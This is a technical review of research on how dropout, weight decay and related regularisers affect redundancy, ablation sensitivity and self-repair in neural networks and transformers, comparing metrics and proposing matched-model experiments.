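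They then removed units one at a time. With dropout, the copying networks kept working until more than half of their units were gone. The XOR networks still failed quickly when the most synergistic units were removed first. This is good evidence that dropout made these networks more robust, but it doesn't show how much of the robustness came from redundancy, since the lesions set units to zero and only the dropout networks had trained with units set to zero.

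Researchers have not agreed on a formula for redundancy, R. One of the two formulas in the study, minimum mutual information, sets R to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Suppose two units each hold an independent random bit and the next layer copies both. Each unit provides one bit about the next layer, so the formula gives one bit of redundancy, even though the units share no information and losing either one destroys half of the total. The study's other formula gives the same answer here. Any regulariser that made each unit more informative about the next layer could therefore appear to increase redundancy.

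Network C again scores the same as A, because a unit that always outputs zero in the intact network carries no information.

### Clusters of units and clusters of weights

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, expected dropout to break up groups of similar units by spreading each function over the whole layer. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying either the dropout rate (up to 0.7), the weight decay or an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights. They kept the 249 networks with at least 80% accuracy. For each hidden layer, they measured how similar every pair of units was and looked for the grouping with the highest modularity score:

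Q = share of all similarity that falls within clusters − share expected by chance

Dropout raised Q much more than weight decay or the L1 penalty did. The number of clusters hardly changed, so Lange and colleagues concluded that the units within each cluster had become near-copies of one another.

Copies raise Q only when they form several separate groups. Two pairs of perfect copies, with no similarity between the pairs, give Q = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In network B, all four units are copies of each other, so the best grouping is a single cluster and Q = 1 − 1 = 0. If dropout made a layer so redundant that its groups merged, Q would fall.

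Some of the eight similarity measures in the study compared how units respond to inputs, and others compared how units affect the output. The two kinds grouped units quite differently, and the effect of dropout was clearest in the measures based on inputs. Units with nearly identical activity may therefore be unable to replace each other, as in Casper and colleagues' example with the large opposing weights.

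Another approach ignores activity and looks for clusters in the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each unit as a point and each weight's absolute size as the strength of a connection. They then divided the network into clusters and computed

n-cut = sum over clusters of (strength of connections leaving the cluster / total strength of connections attached to its units)

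A low n-cut means the network separates easily into clusters. Some distributions of weights produce a low n-cut by chance, so each network was also compared with 50 versions of itself with the weights shuffled within each layer.

In fully connected networks, dropout at p = 0.5 made the weights more clusterable, both in absolute terms and relative to the shuffled versions. Weight decay and an L1 penalty lowered the n-cut before pruning (the removal of small weights), but made the networks less clusterable relative to the shuffled versions. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports that with four clusters, the average n-cut of pruned digit-recognition networks was 2.00 without dropout and 1.84 with it, while the shuffled versions averaged 2.04 in both cases.

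The effect is clear, but a low n-cut can come from specialised clusters as well as redundant ones. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on images containing two digits side by side. In one dataset the digits differed and the answer was the last digit of their sum. In the other, both digits were the same. Relative to their shuffles, networks were more clusterable on the task with different digits, which would make sense if separate clusters handled separate digits. In that case, removing a cluster would lose a digit that no other cluster had processed.

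The n-cut also differs between architectures before training. It was 10.2 to 10.4 in the fully connected networks and 8.45 to 8.63 in VGG, a deeper image network. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the n-cut unchanged, but doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights can change it, even though the network still computes the same function.

### Counting features under dropout

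If copies take up space in a layer, dropout should leave room for fewer distinct features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. If pᵢ is the share of all feature activation that belongs to feature i, the effective feature count is

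F = exp(−Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F = 2.6.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on a set of parity problems, in which the network must tell whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. Higher dropout rates steadily lowered the feature count, by up to half, and narrow networks lost the most. They suggest that dropout makes each feature occupy several units, so the network drops its less essential features. This fits Mianjy and colleagues' finding that dropout favours solutions without the weakest signals.

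However, accuracy also fell, so the dropout networks may have had fewer features because they had learned less. The count is also only indirect evidence of redundancy. Networks A, B and C each carry a single signal, so F should be 1 for all three, no matter how they divide it.

The scale of the activations can also bias the count. The autoencoder minimises its squared error plus a penalty proportional to the feature activations. If one arm's activations are ten times larger, its squared error is a hundred times larger but its penalty is only ten times larger, so the penalty has a tenth of the influence it has in the other arm. Bereska and colleagues found that, with a weak penalty, the count kept growing as they gave the autoencoder more features. A researcher should therefore rescale the activations in both arms to the same typical size and use identical autoencoder settings.

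*Superposition and Dropout*, a blog post about toy autoencoders, includes a control for performance. These models pass known features through a narrower hidden layer, so they can store more features than they have hidden units only by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. With five rarely active features and two hidden units, models without dropout stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Models with dropout stored at most one pair of features per unit, with the two features pointing in opposite directions.

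Dropout also hurt performance, but a model without dropout that was trained only to the same performance still had much more superposition, so weaker learning is unlikely to fully explain why dropout reduced superposition. In one exception, when most features were active at once and differed in importance, dropout encouraged weak, overlapping representations of the less important ones.

A model can have less superposition without having more redundancy. In the model with two units, dropout placed each stored feature on a single unit, so removing that unit would lose the feature. The post suggests that when a feature is spread over more units, dropout is more likely to disturb at least one of them. At p = 0.15, a feature on one unit is undisturbed 85% of the time, but a feature spread over five units is undisturbed only 44% of the time. Copies of a feature would help, but a layer with fewer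 units than features has no room for them.

### Keeping only one head

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found a simple way to reveal redundancy that single ablations miss. They trained a small transformer with two attention layers to label an image by finding its match earlier in the sequence and copying the label. Attention heads that match and copy in this way are called induction heads. The second layer had eight heads. Removing head 3 lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other single head had almost no effect.

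They then removed all the second-layer heads except one. Head 3 alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven heads together. Some of those seven also did well alone. A researcher who only ablated one head at a time would have dismissed most of these heads as irrelevant.

Keeping only one component ablates all the others jointly, so it can reveal the redundancy in network C. The active unit and the backup each produce the full signal alone, so their separate outputs sum to 2, while the intact network outputs 1. A sum above the intact output shows that the components overlap. This method needs only one run per component, far fewer than testing every pair.

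Keeping one head and removing all the others works poorly on a whole model. In GPT-2 small, it would mean removing 143 heads, including the earlier ones that supply the remaining head's input. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the first layer intact. In a larger model, a researcher could test only the heads in the last stage of a circuit, such as the name movers and their backups, and leave the earlier heads intact. The logit difference is a better score than accuracy here, because accuracy has a ceiling of 100% and cannot show how much the heads' contributions overlap.

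The model had no dropout, so this is another case of redundancy without dropout. The redundancy is also static, because all eight heads are in the same layer.

### Why the results do not conflict

Most of these findings are consistent with dropout turning some units into near-copies of others. Copies share information about the next layer, form tighter clusters and leave less room for other features. The retrained probe in Nanda and colleagues' study would not detect a change in how evenly the network uses its copies, and a layer with 2,048 units may already have had many of them. When a network has no room for copies, superposition can instead fall because overlapping features are too easily disturbed.

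This account is plausible but untested. The networks ranged from toy models with two hidden units to a full-sized ResNet50, so the experimental settings may explain as much of the disagreement as the metrics do. Scoring one set of matched models with several metrics would separate the two explanations, with extra training only for the linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

An experiment on ablation sensitivity should use ablation as its main redundancy metric. The best choice is probably the full distribution of drops in logit difference from ablating each component alone, together with keep-only-one scores for the heads that write the answer. Dividing both by the intact model's logit difference makes them comparable between arms. The other metrics are more useful for explaining a difference in sensitivity than for establishing one.

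The last three columns of the table give whether each metric stays comparable between models that differ in width, activation scale or baseline loss.

| Metric | What it detects | What fools it | Width | Activation scale | Baseline loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single-ablation fall | average reliance on one component | uneven splits, backups | no | yes | if divided by the intact score |
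| Largest single-ablation fall | heavy reliance on one component | backups | partly | yes | if divided by the intact score |
| Joint fall minus sum of single falls | backups and overlapping copies | scores with a ceiling | yes, for a fixed set of components | yes | if divided by the intact score |
| Keep-only-one score | what a component can do alone | loss of the inputs it needs | partly | yes | if divided by the intact score |
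| Diffused redundancy | copies that a new probe can use | uneven use of copies, dormant backups | no | mostly | partly |
| Prunability | tolerance of random removals | training with zeros, constant answers | no | yes | no |
| Principal-component redundancy | units that duplicate or combine others | large opposing weights | no | if all units scale together | no |
| Information decomposition | information that two units share | equal amounts of unrelated information | doubtful | depends on the binning | no |
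| Modularity score Q | separate groups of near-copies | one group containing every unit | no | with normalised similarity | doubtful |
| n-cut of the weights | groups with strong internal connections | division of labour | only relative to shuffled weights | if all weights scale together | roughly, within one dataset |
| Effective feature count | number of distinct features | weaker learning | with identical autoencoder settings | after rescaling | no |
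| Superposition in toy models | overlap between known features | partly stored features | no | no | if matched on performance |

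## What experiments with dropout found

Researchers trained networks with dropout and then removed parts of them years before anyone described backup heads. Their results mostly indicate that a network becomes less sensitive to losing a kind of component if training regularly removes that kind. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and translation models, and none of it shows whether later components respond when an earlier one is removed.

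### Removing units from digit classifiers

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Ari Morcos and three colleagues at DeepMind measured sensitivity with cumulative ablation. They set more and more units to zero in a random order and recorded the network's accuracy as they did so. The accuracy curve starts at the intact network's level and ends at chance, which is 10% for a network that recognises the ten digits. The later the curve falls, the less the network relies on any small group of units.

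Researchers trained digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 2,048 units at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels and others learned shuffled labels, which a network can only get right by memorising each image. Memorising does not help with new images, so they measured accuracy on the training images.

Networks trained on true labels and networks trained on shuffled labels both lost very little accuracy until the fraction of units ablated exceeded the dropout rate used in training. Past that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon started to fail, while those trained on true labels were much more robust. The networks trained on true labels were similarly robust whatever their dropout rate.

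Morcos and colleagues had expected the failures. A memorising network with room to spare can protect itself against dropout by copying each piece of information to several units, but it gains almost nothing from making more copies than the dropout rate requires. Suppose an answer depends on ten pieces of information, each held by three units. If a researcher removes a random fraction q of the units, the chance that at least one copy of every piece survives is about

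(1 − q³)¹⁰

The figure is 99% at q = 0.1, 76% at q = 0.3 and 26% at q = 0.5. At p = 0.1, a layer of 2,048 units almost never loses more than 250 of them on a training step, so training creates very little pressure for the network to tolerate losing half.

There is some independent evidence of copying. *RED* (2021) merges redundant neurons to compress networks, and tests this on image networks trained with several dropout rates on the last layer. On average, merging removed more parameters from the networks trained with dropout, although results varied a lot over ten runs. Proca and colleagues' information measure also rose with dropout, but Nanda and colleagues found that dropout had almost no effect on diffused redundancy.

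The main weakness of the digit experiment is that it reports no arm with a dropout rate of zero. Morcos and colleagues did compare true and shuffled labels in digit networks without dropout, but those had 512 units per layer and trained for 640 passes over the data, while the dropout networks had four times as many units per layer and trained for 5,000 passes. The experiment therefore can't show that dropout lowered sensitivity. The networks with true labels might have been just as robust without dropout, or a rate of 0.1 might already have been enough for the full effect, as the linear model suggests.

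Their conclusion is also broader than their evidence. They write that dropout does not prevent over-reliance on single directions beyond the dropout rate used in training, but only the networks trained on shuffled labels clearly showed this. Language models memorise some passages and learn general patterns from the rest, so the same contrast might appear within one model. A researcher could test this by running the cumulative ablation separately on memorised and ordinary text.

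### Overfitting and normalisation also change sensitivity

Dropout could affect ablation sensitivity indirectly, by changing how well a network generalises. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 images with the same architecture and data but different initial weights, data orders and learning rates. The five networks that generalised best were more robust to cumulative ablation than the five that generalised worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. They also tracked one network as it trained on digits, and it started to become less robust to ablation just as it began to overfit.

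These are correlations, and the learning rate may have influenced both generalisation and robustness. But they suggest that dropout could make a network less sensitive to ablation simply by preventing overfitting. Overfitting matters much less for a language model that trains on its text only once, so results from image networks trained for hundreds of passes may overstate dropout's effect on language models.

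Morcos and colleagues also trained four CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation and four without, and those with it were consistently and substantially more robust to cumulative ablation. Batch normalisation does not switch units off during training, so a training choice can lower ablation sensitivity without giving the network practice with missing units. A dropout experiment therefore needs the same kind of normalisation in every arm.

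### Damage to individual classes

Removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. For *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Bolei Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

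They therefore scored each unit by the largest fall in accuracy that removing it caused in any single class. In the fifth convolutional layer of the ordinary network, more than half of the units scored above 10 points. When they trained a version that dropped half of this layer's channels at each step, the scores were much lower throughout the layer.

The layer also had far fewer interpretable units (those whose activity matches a recognisable visual concept). If dropout makes heads in a language model harder to recognise by their function, a rule for finding name movers may work well in one arm of the experiment and badly in the other.

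In the fourth layer, which had no dropout, the scores went up. Zhou and colleagues call this difference between the two trained networks "compensation", but they did not test whether either network's other layers responded when a unit was missing. The result is a good reason to ablate every layer, because dropout may shift the network's reliance from one part to another.

Their comparison has other weaknesses besides the dropout network having been trained with zeroed units. The baseline already used dropout in two later layers, so the experiment tests the effect of adding it to one more. The network with extra dropout was 2% less accurate, and they seem to have trained only one network of each kind for this comparison. Each score is the largest of 365 falls, each measured on 200 images, so chance alone would give a useless unit a score above zero. Chance raises the scores in both networks,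 which probably makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

### Dropout at very low rates

El-Mhamdi and colleagues did include networks trained without dropout. They were interested in hardware whose artificial neurons occasionally fail, so they used much lower dropout rates. They trained small digit classifiers at ten rates from 0 to 0.06 and repeated the experiment ten times. After training, they let each neuron in the first layer fail with probability 0.05.

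For each measurement, they calculated how often it ranked two networks in the wrong order by dropout rate. A measurement unrelated to dropout would be wrong about 50% of the time. The first four rows of the table are for images the networks had not seen in training.

| Measurement | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Error with failures | 5.6% |
| Accuracy with failures | 17.7% |
| Error without failures | 22.0% |
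| Accuracy without failures | 39.9% |
| Estimated variance of the damage | 3.6% |
| Estimated average damage | 40.8% |

The error with failures followed the dropout rate closely, although all ten rates lie within 0.06 of each other. Accuracy followed the dropout rate less closely, probably because a network can become less certain without changing its answer.

The last two rows are a good test of the linear model. They come from formulas that use only the gradients of the intact network. If unit i has activation hᵢ and the output is y, its estimated contribution is cᵢ = hᵢ · ∂y/∂hᵢ. When each unit fails with probability q,

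average fall in output ≈ q · Σ cᵢ

variance of the fall ≈ q · Σ cᵢ²

In the linear model, dropout penalises the sum of squares, which an even split lowers without changing the plain sum. The experiment matches this pattern, since the variance followed the dropout rate almost perfectly and the average hardly followed it at all. These estimates don't involve setting any unit to zero, so the familiarity problem affects them much less than it affects an ordinary ablation.

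El-Mhamdi and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty based on this variance instead of dropout. These networks withstood failures about as well as the dropout networks did. The penalty never switches units off during training, so this is decent evidence that spreading the contributions across units is enough to protect a network.

However, a ranking shows only the direction of an effect, so a small but consistent improvement would produce the same percentages as a large one. A network whose outputs were all slightly smaller would also have a lower variance, even if its computation were distributed in the same way. The error without failures also followed the dropout rate to some extent, so part of the advantage under failures may come from differences between the intact networks.

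### Removing heads from translation models

The closest experiments on attention heads used translation models. These have an encoder, which reads the original sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Some heads work within the encoder, some work within the decoder, and some let the decoder use the encoder's output.

*Scheduled DropHead* describes English–German translation models trained with whole attention heads dropped at a rate of 0.2. One version kept the rate constant. In the scheduled version, the rate fell to zero early in training and then rose again. The researchers then identified the "dominant" head in each layer of the trained models, the one whose removal did the most damage. The table shows how many BLEU points each model lost on average when a dominant head was removed. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100, and the intact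 models scored between 28.4 and 29.6.

| Training | Within the encoder | Decoder to encoder | Within the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 heads per layer, no DropHead | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 16 heads, constant DropHead | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 16 heads, scheduled DropHead | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 32 heads per layer, no DropHead | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 32 heads, constant DropHead | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
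| 32 heads, scheduled DropHead | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

With 16 heads per layer, scheduled DropHead reduced the damage by 40%, 33% and 22% for the three kinds of head. With 32 heads, the reductions were 49%, 41% and 31%. The larger effect makes sense if dropout needs spare components to build redundancy, although the 32 heads were also narrower. The models trained with DropHead also kept more of their BLEU score when the researchers pruned many heads.

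This is good evidence that dropping heads in training makes a model less dependent on its most important ones. The intact DropHead models performed slightly better than the others, so their lower sensitivity does not come from having less performance to lose. But the models were not fully matched, because the researchers also lowered the dropout in the feed-forward layers from 0.3 to 0.2 when they added DropHead. They also don't report how much the damage varied between runs, and some of the differences are only a few hundredths of a point.

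The head-removal results leave out ordinary attention dropout, which is a more serious gap for the suspicion about GPT-2. The researchers trained a model with this dropout, and its BLEU score was the same as the baseline's. Removing that model's dominant heads would have tested almost directly whether GPT-2's kind of dropout protects a model against losing a head.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Alleviating the Inequality of Attention Heads for Neural Machine Translation*, used a harsher form of training as well as a random one. Their models had 144 heads. The random method masked 18 of them in each batch. The harsher method first worked out which 18 heads were the most important for that batch, then masked those. They measured the importance of a head h as

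I = average of |∂L/∂ξ|

where L is the loss and ξ is a switch that multiplies the head's output and normally equals 1.

Random masking roughly halved the variance in importance between heads, and masking the most important heads reduced it by 86% to 89%. These figures are hard to interpret because the average importance changed as well. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives a fairer measure of inequality:

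| Translation into English from | Ordinary training | Random heads masked | Most important heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Romanian | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Vietnamese | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

On this measure, random masking reduced inequality by only 9% to 20%, while masking the most important heads reduced it by half or more. Random masks, which dropout uses, therefore seem to spread importance much less than the variances suggest.

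Sun and colleagues also say that both methods lowered the average importance of heads, which they take as a sign that the model depended less on every head. But masking the most important heads raised the average slightly for Vietnamese (from 17.96 to 18.96) and Turkish (from 83.79 to 85.12). In those two languages, importance was more even across heads, but the model did not depend less on them overall.

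Models trained with either kind of masking kept their translation quality much better when their most important heads were removed after training. They became more robust as the number of heads masked in training rose from 18 to 36 and then 54. The model trained without its most important heads was the steadiest, which the paper attributes to its being accustomed to such situations. This familiarity explanation may well be right.

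All of these models, including the baseline, also had ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.1. The baseline still did badly when it lost its most important heads, so ordinary dropout is not enough to make a translation model robust to losing whole heads. How much it helped is unknown, because no model was trained without it.

### Removing whole layers

Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, dropped entire layers during training, a method they call LayerDrop. They wanted to train one deep model and then cut it to any smaller depth. One test used a 16-layer language model trained with a LayerDrop rate of 0.2.

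Removing every other layer from a model trained with LayerDrop left eight layers, which had a perplexity of 20.78 on validation text without further training. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. Further training improved this only to 20.56. The full model scored 18.3, though on a different set of text, so halving its depth seems to have done fairly modest damage. Models trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after losing layers. The shortened LayerDrop models also did better than shallow models trained from scratch.

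The language model tolerated losing more layers than it usually lost in training. At a rate of 0.2, a 16-layer model loses an average of 3.2 layers per training step, and it loses eight or more on only about 0.7% of steps. Fan and colleagues also observed that their networks tolerated more pruning than the training rate would suggest, though a higher LayerDrop rate gave better results when they removed a large share of the layers. The memorising digit networks, by contrast, began to fail soon after ablation exceeded the rate used in training.

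Removing consecutive layers did much more damage than removing every other one, and the first and last layers were the most important. A dropout experiment that ablates several layers at once should therefore remove the same pattern of layers in each arm, and preferably repeat the comparison with at least one other pattern.

Of all these methods, LayerDrop seems the most likely to produce backup components because it removes an entire output before the later layers run, as in the two-unit linear model where dropout favoured a backup. But the perplexity of the shortened model does not show whether the later layers supplied the missing signal only when it was absent or carried it all along.

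An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by testing whether McGrath and colleagues' measure of compensation is higher in a model trained with LayerDrop than in a matched model trained without it.

### When the network chooses what to keep

Training with missing parts does not always spread a function over more components. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with about 3 million parameters on simple children's stories. Extra gating weights scored the attention and MLP units for each input, and a masked version of the model kept only the k highest-scoring ones. The training loss was the sum of the intact model's loss and the masked model's loss. After training, Ferrao and colleagues removed the gates and tested the remaining ordinary transformer.

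They then used an automatic method to find the circuit for the indirect-object task. The method leaves out connections between components if removing them changes the output by less than a set threshold. The ordinary model's circuit had 79 connections, while a self-ablating model with k = 4 had 30. Perplexity was 5.73 for the ordinary model and 6.58 for the self-ablating one.

Learned gates probably affect redundancy differently from dropout because of how the mask is chosen during training. Dropout can remove any unit at random, so a network benefits from having backup copies of a function in other units. With learned gates, the network can keep the units it needs for a particular input, so it can rely on a few units for a function without risking their removal. Training with ablations could therefore make a model more or less redundant, depending on how predictable the ablations are.

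The evidence for this is still thin. When units were selected separately in each layer, the circuits had 36, 30, 54 and 36 connections at k = 8, 4, 2 and 1, with no clear trend. A small circuit can also hide redundancy, because if two connections carry the same signal, the method can delete one without harm but then has to keep the other. A test of self-repair would have helped to distinguish a localised function from one with hidden backups, but Ferrao and colleagues did not include such a test.

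### The missing self-repair experiment

The experiments with dropout are good evidence that training a model with one kind of removal makes it less sensitive to that kind, but they do not show that anything takes over the function of the missing component.

Removing a dominant attention head linking the decoder to the encoder in a translation model lowered BLEU by 1.05 points after ordinary training and by 0.70 after training with scheduled DropHead. The DropHead model's dominant heads may have contributed less to begin with, or later components may have compensated more for the loss or coped better with a missing input. BLEU measures only the final translation, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

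Rushing and Nanda's self-repair formula could help with the decoder, but it would not work for the encoder heads. Those heads write to a separate stream that reaches the output only through the decoder, so they have no direct effect on the logits. A GPT-like model doesn't have this problem because all of its heads write to the same residual stream.

Researchers have studied self-repair in such models in much more detail, but only in finished models and without varying the dropout. Gong and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and eight other models from six architecture families. Ahmad and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and four larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, produced 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from other components that began to contribute more, and the rest came from weaker suppression of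 the right answer and from the final normalisation. The suspicion about dropout mainly concerns the 0.51, since a backup would appear there.

These studies add a little evidence on whether compensation needs dropout. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-2 used dropout at p = 0.1, while recent open models such as LLaMA do not report using any. Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights in Llama-3-8B, one of the four larger models they studied. If that model was trained without dropout, this is another example of compensation without it. But Llama, like Chinchilla, differs from GPT-2 in many ways besides dropout.

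As of December 2026, arXiv appears to have no study that trains matched language models with and without dropout and then measures their self-repair. This is surprising, because Wang and colleagues asked for work on the question in 2022 and suitable models may already exist. Liu and colleagues say they released their code and pretrained models. They looked for redundancy only by editing the models, and decided against causal probes because of evidence that the results of such probes depend heavily on the input.

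Their Pythia models are the best starting point. They trained both sizes at p = 0 and p = 0.3, and also tested p = 0.15 at the larger size with three seeds per rate. The dropout acts inside the attention and MLP blocks and does not remove whole heads, so it is closer to GPT-2's dropout than to DropHead. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in the original Pythia-160M, so a researcher can check the method against their measurements before comparing the new models.

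Liu and colleagues give the length of the Pythia runs as up to 1.5 million steps in one place and roughly 220,000 in another, so a researcher should confirm that the released checkpoints match. The models with dropout have a higher loss, so the second comparison, at equal loss, matters here too.

If the models trained at p = 0.3 showed no more self-repair than the models trained without dropout, this would be fairly strong evidence against the suspicion at these model sizes, because 0.3 is three times GPT-2's dropout rate. If they showed more, the next step would be to check whether the difference held across seeds and at equal loss.

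## What experiments with weight decay and noise found

Most research on weight decay in transformers examines the weights or the strategy a model learns, and very little of it removes components. These findings still matter for an ablation experiment, because changing the weight decay can change what the model learns and therefore what there is to ablate. The research on noise is older and includes removal tests, but mainly on small classifiers.

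### Why weight decay lowers the rank of attention matrices

The weight matrices of an attention head work in pairs. The product of the key and query matrices determines where the head looks, and the product of the value and projection matrices determines what it writes. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, showed what weight decay does to such products. For two matrices A and B,

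(λ/2) · (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ λ · (sum of the singular values of ABᵀ)

The singular values measure how strongly a matrix transmits each of its independent directions, and its rank is the number of singular values above zero. The two sides are equal whenever training with this penalty settles at a minimum. Kobayashi and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised version of training, the gap between the two sides shrinks exponentially, so the penalty on singular values takes effect long before training ends. The penalty on singular values is the matrix version of the lasso-like penalty in the linear model.

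They showed that in a linear network with two layers and uncorrelated inputs, weight decay subtracts λ from each singular value of the product of the two weight matrices and sets any smaller than λ to zero. Suppose the singular values that best fit the data are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and λ is 0.5. The product keeps three directions, with singular values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If the network had a single weight matrix instead, weight decay would divide all five values by 1.5 and the rank would stay at five.

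The proof covers AdamW only under simplifying assumptions, so they also trained a two-layer attention-only model on a recall task, a 125-million-parameter language model, and an image transformer. They varied only the decay on the attention weights. In all three models, stronger decay lowered the rank, measured as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their total. The rank was already noticeably lower at λ = 0.1, a common setting for large models. In the released weights of Llama 2 7B, the two sides of the inequality are almost equal, as the theory predicts, but there is no matched Llama without weight decay to compare it with.

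*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect in language models of up to 4 billion parameters. Rank fell as weight decay increased, but the matrices were still close to full rank at a decay of 0.1, and the value-projection products were close to full rank even at 1.0. The difference could come from the models, the length of training or the measure of rank. A researcher should therefore measure the rank in each arm instead of assuming that weight decay has lowered it.

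The cost in language-model loss was small. The table gives some of the test perplexities that Kobayashi and colleagues measured for the 125-million-parameter model.

| Decay on MLP weights | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

A little attention decay helped, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.25 increased perplexity by 0.03 to 0.12 (at most 1%), depending on the MLP decay. The smallest of these increases could be due to chance, since the standard errors are mostly 0.02 or 0.03. Such small differences are convenient for an ablation experiment, because arms that differ only in attention decay have nearly the same loss after the same number of steps.

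### Whether low-rank heads are more or less redundant

Rank describes a single head, so it doesn't measure how much two heads overlap. Suppose two heads attend to the same token, and there are two useful signals to write, each of size 1.

| What the heads write | Rank of each head | Effect of removing one head |
|---|---|---|
| Each writes half of both signals | 2 | both signals fall by half |
| Each writes one whole signal | 1 | one signal disappears |
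| Each writes half of the first signal, and neither writes the second | 1 | the first signal falls by half |

If weight decay moves a network from the first row to the second, the heads become less redundant. This is plausible when the heads are not perfect copies, because the lasso-like penalty favours whichever head can carry a signal at a lower penalty. If weight decay moves the network to the third row, the rank falls by the same amount but the heads remain copies of each other. This could happen if decay removes weak signals and leaves every head with the same strong ones. Xiao and colleagues' proposition about identical query matrices also supports this possibility, but only when the sum of the matrices is fixed.

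The weight decay penalty is the same whether the network shares the signals or divides them, because the singular values add up to 2 in both of the first two rows. The penalty in the third row is half as large, but the network loses a signal.

Some direct evidence about overlap comes from very small models. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained transformers without dropout on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 97. Verma measured the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of heads in the same layer. With weight decay at λ = 10, the patterns were identical.

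This came with a failure to learn the task, so it may not be the extreme redundancy it resembles. The decay probably shrank the weights so much that every head spread its attention evenly, which would make the heads identical because none did anything useful. The results are less clear at ordinary decay strengths. In the main training setup, head similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time the model learned to generalise, then fell to 0.88 while accuracy held steady. Head similarity therefore depends on the stage of training as well as the decay, and neither interpretation of low rank has much support yet.

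### When weight decay changes the algorithm

Verma's models also learned different solutions at different strengths of weight decay. Below a λ of about 0.016, they usually memorised the training examples and did not generalise. At λ = 0.1, nearly all of them learned the general rule, after an average of about 1,090 passes over the data, compared with 83 passes at λ = 2. If a researcher ablated models from these two groups after 500 passes, those trained at λ = 0.1 would typically still rely on memorised answers, while those trained at λ = 2 would already use the rule. A difference in their sensitivity to ablation would then be weak evidence about redundancy.

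Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found a similar change in models that could solve the same task in two ways. Each input was a series of eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. During training, the series always included images of the same class as the unlabelled one, and each class always had the same label. The model could therefore find a matching image and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or store every class's label in its weights.

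They tested the two strategies separately. To test in-context learning, they gave two classes new labels, 0 and 1, at random for each input, so memorised labels were useless. To test memorisation, they left out all images of the class in question, so there was nothing to copy.

Without regularisation, the models first learned to copy from the context. Over very long training, up to 50 million steps, memorisation slowly replaced this in-context learning, even though the training loss kept falling. With a moderate L2 penalty, which adds the squared weights to the loss, in-context learning lasted until training ended. With a penalty above 0.0001, in-context learning faded, and the models did not learn to memorise either.

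Singh and colleagues then applied weight decay to one kind of layer at a time. In-context learning faded much less when they applied it only to the MLP layers, but still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers. They suggest that the model stores memorised labels in its MLP layers, so decay there penalises memorising and lets the copying strategy persist. The models were small (12 layers with a width of 64) and each setting had only two seeds, but the result fits this explanation well.

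*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) reaches a related conclusion with a much simpler model. Its attention head keeps getting stronger unless an L2 penalty acts on it, so in-context learning never fades without that penalty. As the MLP memorises the answers, the gradient that strengthens the head becomes tiny, and even a weak penalty can then reduce the head's strength. Singh and colleagues' transformers lost in-context learning without any penalty, so the simple model leaves out at least one cause of the fading. But both results suggest that which strategy survives depends on where the decay acts as well as how strong it is.

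A regulariser can change which algorithm a model learns. This is a serious problem for matched models, because the two arms then no longer contain the same mechanism to ablate. Suppose one arm copies labels with its attention heads and the other has memorised them in its MLPs. Removing the copying heads would ruin the first arm's performance and hardly affect the second's. The second arm would look more redundant, although it has no spare copies and just doesn't use those heads for the task. Ablating MLP layers would give the opposite result.

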